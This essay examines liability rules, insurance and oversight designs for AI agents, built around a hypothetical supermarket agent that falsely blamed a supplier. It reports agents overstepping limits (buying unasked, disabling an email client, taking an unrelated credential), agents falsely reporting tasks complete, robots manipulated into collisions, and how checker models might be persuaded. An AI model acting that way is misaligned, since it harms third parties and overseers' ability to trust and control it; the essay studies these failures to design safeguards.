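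This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. It may be right in the long run, but the market would work by letting badly organised A-corps fail, and each failure could leave somebody unpaid.

### A $50,000 deposit and $400,000 of harm

Several designs would require an agent to put money at risk before it starts work. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) requires a security deposit from agents that check assets on a trading platform. The platform keeps part of the deposit if an agent acts maliciously or fails in its duties. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time, or holding back an agent's pay until its work passes verification.

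In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) starts from the problem that a new agent has nothing to deposit. The agent could instead stake its reputation, a public score based on its past work, and lose some of it if it defaults. That might reassure a lender who can look up the score, but it doesn't help a supplier who has never heard of the agent and needs to pay staff.

Suppose the supermarket is in the US and its agent has a $50,000 deposit. The email falsely accuses the supplier, which loses $400,000 in sales and has a valid claim for all of it. Who pays the $350,000 that the deposit doesn't cover?

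| Rule | Where the $50,000 goes | Who bears the other $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered owner answers for everything | To the supplier | The shop, or the supplier if the shop can't pay |
| The agent answers from its own assets | To the supplier | The supplier, unless the agent owns more |
| A-corp | To the supplier | The supplier, unless a court holds the shop liable as owner or for its own carelessness |
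| Digital peculium without insurance | To the supplier | The supplier |
| Deposit forfeited to a platform | To the platform's funds | The supplier, unless those funds or a lawsuit pay |
| Compulsory insurance with a $1 million limit | To the supplier, as the shop's share of the claim | The insurer |
| Compensation fund | To the supplier | Everyone who pays into the fund, up to its limit |

A forfeited deposit does not necessarily compensate the victim. *AgentCity* (2026) sets out a code for an economy of agents, under which half of a forfeited stake goes to a treasury and half to an insurance pool. Of the $50,000, the treasury would take $25,000 and the pool the rest, which could reach the supplier only if the pool covers outsiders.

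The cap also changes how much care the owner takes. If the chance of such an email is 1% a year, the expected harm is $4,000 a year. An owner who is liable for all of it will buy a precaution that removes the risk for $1,500 a year. An owner who can lose only the deposit expects to lose $500 a year and won't buy the precaution, so the supplier carries most of the risk without knowing it.

Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can see what the owner does. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, cover for the missing $350,000 should cost about $3,500 a year. If the insurer waives this premium for owners who take the precaution, spending $1,500 saves $4,000 in premium and expected loss. If the insurer can't tell careful owners from careless ones and charges everyone the same, the precaution again saves only $500 in expected loss.

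A fund creates weaker incentives but covers more victims. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to pay people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for agents would help the victim of an ownerless agent, even if the agent had no assets. The $350,000, spread over 100,000 registered agents, comes to $3.50 each. A fund looks better than legal standing in such cases, because a victim who sues an agent can recover only what the agent owns.

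### Whom a legal person protects

The main objection to legal standing is that people would use it to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), partly in response to the European Parliament. They accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but argue that the machine could then take on liability that belongs to the people who made or used it, while victims would have no good way to hold the machine to account.

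One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing its creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the states were not liable, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would still leave an A-corp's owners at risk of losing everything they had put in. Courts could also "pierce the veil" and make the owners pay personally if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. A person who carelessly built or instructed a harmful agent would remain liable for that carelessness. If these safeguards proved too weak, they say, legislatures could remove the limit on liability.

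These protections are less dependable than they sound. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite on this point, a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The defendant allegedly ran his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone did not make him personally liable, and that raising the insurance minimum was a matter for the legislature. Somebody could similarly split a business among agents with $50,000 deposits. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, and less often for accidents and other wrongs than for broken contracts. That figure leaves out victims who didn't sue because they thought a lawsuit was hopeless.

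The objection is strong against a small deposit with limited liability and much weaker against a large deposit combined with insurance. In the second case, most of the supplier's protection comes from the insurance, which a legislature could require the shop to carry without making the agent a legal person.

Arbel and colleagues report that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks criminals would be their main users. They answer that an A-corp, unlike many existing companies, must disclose its owners, and that the US could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power. How well that refusal would work depends on what markets and computing power the agents can get elsewhere. Marino (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argues that cryptocurrency could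 lead to new kinds of harm because it lets agents act anonymously and without human control. Xu values the same technology because it lets an agent open an account without anyone's permission.

### Would a penalty change what an agent does?

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Xu wants agents to be economic peers of humans but writes that an agent cannot be "imprisoned or fined in any meaningful way". Arbel and colleagues disagree. They say an agent doesn't need to feel fear or regret to be deterred. It only needs to adjust its behaviour when the consequences change, as agents already do when a tool is slow or a method fails. They have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

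A simulation like that shows that a model can weigh a penalty when it is presented with one. It is less clear that a model would consider its deposit while dealing with spoiled yoghurt. A fine would not have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from submitting the form in Anthropic's test, because the model didn't think it was breaking the rule. The supermarket's agent may also have been sure that the batch was bad.

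Fines have some effect on human offenders, even though they too make mistakes and misjudge risks. But a person usually remembers paying a fine, while an agent may start its next task with no record of the last one unless someone has given it a memory or retrained the model.

Copying makes deterrence harder still. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials after a penalty, much as some directors close an indebted company and open another the next day. They would discourage this by requiring a new deposit each time or putting new agents from the same operator on probation.

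They also point out that penalties have uses besides deterrence. Even if the threat of a penalty has no effect on an agent, cancelling its registration takes a faulty system out of service, and its deposit pays part of the victim's loss if the rules send it to the victim. These replies are persuasive, but they apply equally well when the agent is property and the deposit belongs to the shop.

### What insurers offer and exclude

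Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and in 2025 and 2026 some were trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

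Under the narrower form, the supermarket would probably have no cover for the email but would still be covered for a shopper hit by a robot. The broader form might exclude both, since the robots' command to move came from a generative model.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and the management of employee benefits. It applies to claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time.

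Other firms have begun to sell insurance for AI. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. According to the Financial Times, it pays only if the tool does worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The policy may not cover a single bad email. If the insurer expected the model to make up a claim once in every 1,000 messages, one such message would not trigger a payout, even if it ruined the supplier. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard, so it at least tries to distinguish careful owners from careless ones.

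Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI agents. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of the same agent may make the same mistake, so their errors don't average out. If a model update led the agents of 5,000 shops to accuse a supplier in the same week, at $400,000 a claim, insurers would owe $2 billion. Premiums of $4,000 a shop would bring in $20 million that year.

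If a legislature required insurance for agents while insurers excluded the risk, it would in effect ban agents for everyone except firms large enough to insure themselves. The US faced a similar problem with nuclear power. It requires reactor operators to buy the private insurance that is available, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators must contribute to the remainder, up to a limit.

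## Approval before each act, or freedom within limits

Deposits, insurance and lawsuits may compensate the supplier, but only after the email has gone out. To prevent such emails, some people want a person to approve every act that could matter to somebody. Others would set limits in advance, let the agent act freely within them and involve a person only for exceptions. Either approach could have stopped the apology from being sent. They would have treated the robots differently, because a strict approver would have kept them waiting until someone had looked at the cabinet.

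### A person for every consequential act

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a widely cited argument for keeping people in control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* sorts AI systems into five levels by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level the system writes and runs new code, and it can go beyond any constraint that people set. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at this level.

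Their reasons also apply at lower levels of autonomy. They review 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with each level. An early mistake spreads through the later steps. Acts that look safe individually can also cause harm together. For example, clearing a shelf and emailing customers are both ordinary acts, but if the email is about contamination, the empty shelf makes it look like a confirmed fact.

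They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found that there were no missiles. The people were useful because they had a second source of information, as did the supermarket employee, who could put a hand in the cabinet. This is a better argument for sign-off than any general claim that people are wiser than machines.

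Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents and do not ask for approval of every act, though the title of their paper could easily suggest that they do. They ask for clear boundaries, reliable ways to override an agent and better tests of whether it stays inside its limits. The supermarket's agent can use only the tools that the integrator connected, so it belongs on the fourth level, which they would allow. Their description of the market is now out of date. They wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own, but Andon Labs has since given Luna a corporate card.

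Willison comes closer to the strict view with his rule that a human should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people, however small the effect. Under this rule, Mona could have ordered 6,000 napkins for the Stockholm café without approval, because the order wasted only her owners' money, but she would have needed approval before taking up five minutes of a supplier's time.

The argument from consent supports this rule. Sign-off takes up a manager's time, but the shop is the one that benefits from the agent. If the shop saves that time by dropping sign-off, the supplier bears the extra risk without having agreed to it or gained anything from it. Sign-off also makes it easier to say who decided, because a manager who has read an accusation against the supplier and pressed "send" cannot say afterwards that nobody at the shop chose to make it.

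The rule needs a definition of "consequential", and somebody has to apply it. If the agent decides which acts need approval, the safeguard depends on the same judgment it is meant to check. The shop can avoid this by attaching the requirement to the tool, so that a person must approve every use of the email function, even when the agent considers the message harmless.

### What the law requires

Several laws already require human review, but mainly for decisions about individuals. None of the three below would clearly have stopped the supermarket's email.

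The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision with the person's express consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where the law authorises it. It must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. In those cases, a human might not be involved until after the decision.

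A company can't satisfy the rule by hiring someone to click "accept". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, repeats EU guidance that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it.

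If Luna had interviewed applicants in the EU and rejected them on its own, Article 22 would very likely have applied, because the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Article 22 does not protect the supermarket's supplier, because the supplier is a company and the email was not a decision about anyone's personal data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop the change, and welcomed this. The UK has rewritten its own version of the article. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in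 it, and anyone applying the test has to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

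Article 14 requires approval before the act only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

The provider carries most of these duties, though the deployer controls much of what makes oversight fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that focusing on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the shop using the system decides whether one tired employee must handle 200 alerts in a shift.

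The duties will also apply later than planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include managing employees, and August 2028 for products under Annex I, in place of 2 August 2026. Annex III would probably cover an agent that evaluates staff attendance, as Luna did, but it does not cover one that monitors yoghurt.

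Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

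Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation that sponsored the bill, said in a statement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office that she wanted "human oversight over decisions that impact a worker's paycheck or livelihood". The law covers less than that. It leaves out hiring, promotion and job assignments, which a 2025 bill of the same name would have covered, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

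The law's effect will depend on the meaning of "primarily", which the statute does not define, as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. The burden of proof helps employees, because once it is clear that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. An earlier version would also have let workers sue, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

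Andon Labs could easily have complied with the statute when it dismissed Luna's late employee, by having someone check the shift records and give the worker a written notice with a human contact. But the statute lets the reviewer use the same data as the system, so if the clock had been wrong, the reviewer could have confirmed the mistake in good faith. The people who confirmed that no missiles were coming, by contrast, had looked at a different set of instruments.

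### Limits first, people for the exceptions

Suppose the supermarket's agent carries out 400 acts a day, mostly reorders, price changes and stock counts. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take someone three hours and twenty minutes, and the answer would nearly always be yes. Probably nobody would read the 300th request as carefully as the first. On the second view, the shop should spend that time on the two or three acts that could hurt someone, and let software enforce limits on the rest.

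A limit in software also works at any hour and in the same way every time. It can hold even when an attacker has taken over the agent, whereas a human approver may see only the hijacked agent's explanation. Waiting for approval can also be risky, since bad yoghurt would stay on sale until the manager arrived.

AI companies have built most of their agents to act freely within limits and to seek approval only for selected acts. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. According to its system card, Operator was trained to ask the user before it placed an order or sent an email, to refuse some tasks, such as bank transactions, and to pause on certain sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. In OpenAI's own tests, the model asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have, while a lock in the email software would have required confirmation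 for every email.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files freely but by default asks before it changes one or runs most commands. Users can write rules that allow an act, forbid it or require the agent to ask first, and a rule that forbids an act overrides one that allows it. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which a second model checks proposed acts in place of the user. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user who will be away sign a "mandate" beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy and the most it may pay.

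These companies sell agents, and an agent that keeps interrupting is harder to sell. But their customers seem to want much the same arrangement. Most of the 370 executives in Elsayed and Jones' survey demanded automated blocks, and 76.1% rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper gives only the share who rated it *highly* critical (40%), so that figure can't be compared with the other two. Credo AI, which ran the survey, sells governance software.

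The weak point in this view is that something has to recognise the exceptions. *Agents of Chaos* uses a scale of autonomy on which a level-two agent can carry out well-defined tasks, while a level-three agent can also notice that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in the study acted with the freedom of level two and lacked this further ability. They asked for instructions far more often than the researchers had expected, but at the wrong times. The supermarket's agent did not treat the yoghurt as an exception, so it would not have called anyone. The shop therefore has to define the exceptions itself, in terms that software can test, such as "any message to someone outside the company".

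### Lists, caps and credentials

The simplest limit is a list of either the only acts an agent may take or the only acts it may not. When someone forgets to put a needed act on a list of allowed acts, work stops and somebody soon complains, but an agent may carry out an act missing from a forbidden list unnoticed for weeks, as with the Philadelphia tip line.

A list of allowed acts fails when an entry is too broad. Permission to use the web browser covers both looking up a recipe and filing a police report, and permission to write to suppliers covers Mona's emails marked "EMERGENCY". A missing entry can also lead an agent to do something worse. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. An agent that can't carry out an instruction needs a permitted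 way to report that and stop.

Caps limit how much of an allowed act the agent can do. A cap of 50 items per order would have prevented Andon Market's order of 1,000 toilet bowl covers. But a cap on single purchases doesn't limit repetition, since an agent with a £200 limit can spend £9,950 in fifty purchases of £199. The shop also needs a daily cap on the combined spending of all its agents. Caps do little about acts whose harm doesn't depend on quantity, such as emailing a journalist, because any sensible cap would allow one email.

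Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that open other systems. Unlike instructions, they limit an agent regardless of what it concludes, because it can't act without the right token. Companies often give agents far too many. Elsayed and Jones describe "permission inheritance", in which an agent runs with all the access of the employee who created it. One healthcare practitioner explained how this can expose patient records. An employee who is allowed to see the records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague can then get them by asking the agent.

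The remedy is to give each agent its own account, with access only to what its task needs and only for as long as the task lasts. Security engineers call this least privilege. It fails if the agent can get hold of other credentials, as happened at PocketOS when its coding agent picked up a token from an unrelated file. It also can't help when the task itself requires dangerous access, since an agent that sends the weekly newsletter, for example, has to be able to reach every customer.

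### Holds, second approvals and automatic checks

A holding period, such as an hour's delay on every outgoing email, gives the manager time to cancel. The delay does little harm when the message isn't urgent, but it only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. A shop that can't be sure anyone will look should require approval. A staged release is a useful compromise for large mailings. The first 50 customers receive the email, and the rest get it only after a person has seen the replies. That would have limited the damage among customers, though not with the newspaper.

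Approval by two people suits rare acts with permanent effects. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one bad message in five. If they judge independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first has approved, the shop pays for two people and still lets through one in five. This is why it matters that Article 14 requires two people to verify biometric matches "separately". The reviewers should also have different information. Two managers who read the same summary by the agent will probably make the same mistake, so one of them should phone the supplier.

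Software can also check proposed acts before they happen. A fixed rule might block any outgoing message that contains a name from the shop's list of suppliers. Such a rule is predictable and needs little computing power. It would have caught the apology, but it would miss a message that referred to a supplier only as "the dairy on Mill Lane". A second AI model could catch that phrase, but it may overlook the same problems as the first model, or wrongly approve an act because of the first model's explanation.

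Anthropic tried to deal with the last problem in its auto mode by hiding the agent's commentary from the checking model, so that the agent could not persuade it to allow an act. In the company's published tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary acts but missed 17% of 52 acts from real use in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample was small and the cases were hard. Even so, a checker like that is a good safeguard for the shop's email only if there is another one in place.

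### Stopping an agent and tracing its acts

A stop control ends an activity that has already begun. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a "safe state", and planning for that takes more thought than adding a stop button. If the manager stops a mailing after 3,000 of 8,000 emails, some customers have read an accusation and others haven't, and the shop still has to decide what to tell each group. The control should withdraw the agent's credentials and empty its message queue, not just instruct it to stop.

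Stopping an agent is harder when it can start other agents. One practitioner asked Elsayed and Jones, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Others feared agents that would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. If the supermarket's agent has passed the mailing to an outside marketing agent, stopping the first leaves the second running. The supermarket needs a list of everything its agent can call on and a way to cut off each item.

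Logs are needed to work out which limit failed, though they do not prevent anything directly. In a tamper-resistant log, the system typically computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A company that controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain undetected, unless it regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its insurer.

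A complete log can still contain false statements. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported tasks as complete when they were not, so the facts in the log should come from the email server and the stock system, and the agent's own account should be recorded as an unverified claim. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones also wanted a record of the steps the agent took and the permissions it held at the time. Someone also has to read the log, and in the case of the Philadelphia tip, nobody did for more than two months.

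An identifier ties each agent to a person. Nearly all of the ten people Elsayed and Jones interviewed agreed that a company should begin with an inventory of its agents that records who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. Some interviewees had thousands of agents to catalogue, many built by employees with no technical training. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents their own entries in a company's directory and lets the company assign a human sponsor to each. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agents in February 2026, and *Agents of Chaos* lists identity and authorisation among the initiative's priorities.

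An identifier helps only if other systems verify it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which somebody impersonated an agent's owner, and warns against confusing a displayed name with verified authority. Names also go out of date when people change jobs. It is worse if the company names a junior employee who cannot change the agent's limits or switch it off, because this gives the supplier somebody to blame without giving anyone control.

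### Limits for robots

Engineers built limits into robots' hardware and simple control software long before anyone connected robots to language models, and the limits still belong there. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have manipulated AI-controlled robots into harmful acts, including deliberate collisions, with the same kinds of tricks that work on chatbots. If a separate controller enforces the speed limit, the robot stays within it even when the model, through error or manipulation, commands a higher speed.

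Zone limits keep a robot out of certain areas. Speed limits matter most in combination with distance, because a robot near a person has to be able to stop before they meet. Engineers add up how far each can travel before the robot stops. Suppose a shopper walks at 1.6 metres a second, a common assumption in safety standards, and the robot moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds. The shopper covers 0.8 metres in that time, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. So the robot must start reacting when the shopper is still 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error. In a two-metre aisle, it would hardly move while anyone was shopping, which is a good reason to run it before the shop opens.

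Force limits apply when contact happens anyway. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, suggests maximum forces for each part of the body. For contact that presses or traps someone, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 65 newtons on the face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes much of this material.

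Neither document was written for a supermarket. The 2025 edition excludes service robots that the public can approach, and the force figures are for adult workers, not toddlers or frail customers. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is a closer match because it deals with robots that assist people in everyday settings. The shop should ask the manufacturer which standard its robots meet and whether that standard covers customers, because a general claim of ISO compliance would not establish either.

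A safe stop depends on what the robot is doing. Electrical safety standards distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking before cutting it, and stopping with the power still on. A robot holding a heavy crate may drop it if its power is cut, so it should brake and secure the load first. A robot that stops where it is could also block a fire exit. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe position. Perlo and colleagues complain that the overlap between the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act is confusing, which is a problem for small manufacturers.

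A robot can obey all of these limits and still lack common sense. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. It could do this while moving slowly and gently inside its permitted zone.

### A permission table for the shop

The supermarket can combine these mechanisms in one page of rules. Suppose Ruth manages the shop, Owen is the employee on duty and Farah is in charge of food safety for the company. Each act has one owner, who answers for how the rule works in practice even when a second person has to approve the act. The last column is as important as the rule because the trouble began before the manager arrived.

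| Act | Rule | Owner | If the owner doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting sales | The agent may block one product at the tills. Only a person can lift the block. | Owen | The block stays |
| Moving stock to a back room | The robots may move up to 200 pots, only into the cold room and only while the aisle is empty. | Owen | The pots stay in the cold room |
| Destroying stock | The agent has no access to waste disposal. Farah and Ruth both approve, after keeping samples. | Farah | The pots stay in the cold room |
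| Telling a regulator | The agent drafts a report immediately and phones Farah, who checks it and sends it. | Farah | The agent phones Ruth, then the director on call, but never sends the report itself |
| Emailing customers | The agent drafts from agreed wording, addressed only to people who bought the product. Ruth reads it and sends it. | Ruth | The draft waits, and the agent phones her deputy |
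| Naming a supplier | Software blocks supplier names in outgoing messages. Ruth and Farah both approve, after a test result or a call to the supplier. | Farah | The message goes through its normal approval without the name |

Blocking the yoghurt at the tills removes most of the risk. The block takes effect at once, a person can undo it in seconds, and it creates no tripping hazard. Once the yoghurt can't be sold, the robots don't need to start right away, so Owen has time to check the cabinet first.

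The rule for destroying yoghurt is stricter than for taking it off the shelf. The shop can't put yoghurt back on sale after throwing it away, even if the sensor was wrong. It also can't send the yoghurt to a laboratory, which it may need to do to show where the batch went bad if the supplier sues over an accusation.

The hardest row to settle is the one on reporting to the regulator. EU food law requires a food business to inform the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe it has sold something harmful, and Britain kept this rule after Brexit. That is a reason to let the agent send the report. But a warm sensor and one upset stomach may not be reason enough, and a false report would take up an inspector's day. Farah can make that judgment in a few minutes if her phone is on. The company therefore has to pay for a proper on-call rota, and a shop that won't do so shouldn't rely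 on this row.

Both sides could object to parts of the table. Someone who wants approval before each act could say that halting sales costs the supplier money before anyone has looked at the cabinet. A supporter of limits could argue that the agreed warning to customers, something like "we have removed this yoghurt from sale while we check it", is harmless enough to send automatically, and that people who bought a pot yesterday may eat it while Ruth is on the train. Whether the warning should wait for her depends on how likely the yoghurt is to be bad and how ill it could make customers.

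The table also needs a limit across its rows. An agent that decided the whole dairy cabinet was unsafe could block forty products without breaking the rule for any of them, and Owen would have nothing to sell for breakfast when he opened the shop. With a cap of three blocked products a day, the agent would have to reach a person by phone before blocking a fourth.

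## Whether human approvers catch mistakes

Ruth's approval protects the supplier only if she notices that something is wrong with the email. In November 2026 Matt Smith, an analyst at the investment firm Rebellionaire, apparently overlooked a much more obvious mistake. He gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list, which had no eggs on it, and ended up with 72 eggs. Smith posted part of the conversation that followed, and *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes it. The agent told him that it had put four cartons of 18 "in the cart you checked out" and that it couldn't explain why.

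Heute's *KI bestellt 72 Eier* says the agent sent the eggs to Smith's home and leaves out the checkout. That omission matters because, if the agent's account is right, a person approved this purchase. In an earlier case in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought them without his permission. A required sign-off would have given Fowler a chance to stop the order, but Smith had that chance and the eggs were still delivered.

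An unwanted item in a shopping cart is among the easiest mistakes for a reviewer to catch, because the cart shows each item and its quantity, and the buyer knows what he wanted. An apology that blames a supplier is harder to review, because Ruth can't tell from the text whether the supplier is at fault.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, is the recent experiment closest to the supermarket case, because it tested everyday acts on people who don't work in software. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 acts, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every act blocked 59.6% of the acts that went too far.

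They were most careful about a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only 21% approved. By contrast, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, since many travellers would welcome such a call. It is harder to defend the 35% who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had mentioned.

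Reviewers do worse when the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file with a dull name, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55% of the unsafe ones.

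Checking doesn't help much if it is the wrong kind. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They nearly always did some checking of their own, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five cases, a programmer produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

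The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

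| Reviewers | What they judged | How many were bad | Share of bad ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people outside software (Yan) | An assistant's everyday acts | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| 20 volunteers with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | Requests to send, share or buy | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| 36 programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | An agent's finished code | 2 of 6 hidden, 2 more obvious | 39% of the hidden ones |
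| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | Commands during coding | 1 in a session | 13.6% |

The tasks differ too much to compare directly, and a tester in somebody else's practice environment has little to lose. But reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest, which fits an older result. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in images resembling airport X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If Ruth sees one bad email in a thousand, she will probably do worse than Yan's participants, who met an unwanted act every two or three requests.

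Evidence on physical work is scarce. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a team of AI agents worked with a person at an X-ray facility. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents found many of the others by reading code and logs, while the person was useful for checking whether the results made physical sense.

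### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue can each lead a reviewer to approve actions without properly checking them. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a study in which 80 students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that needed a response. Students with an aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, even though they could see the same gauges.

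Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

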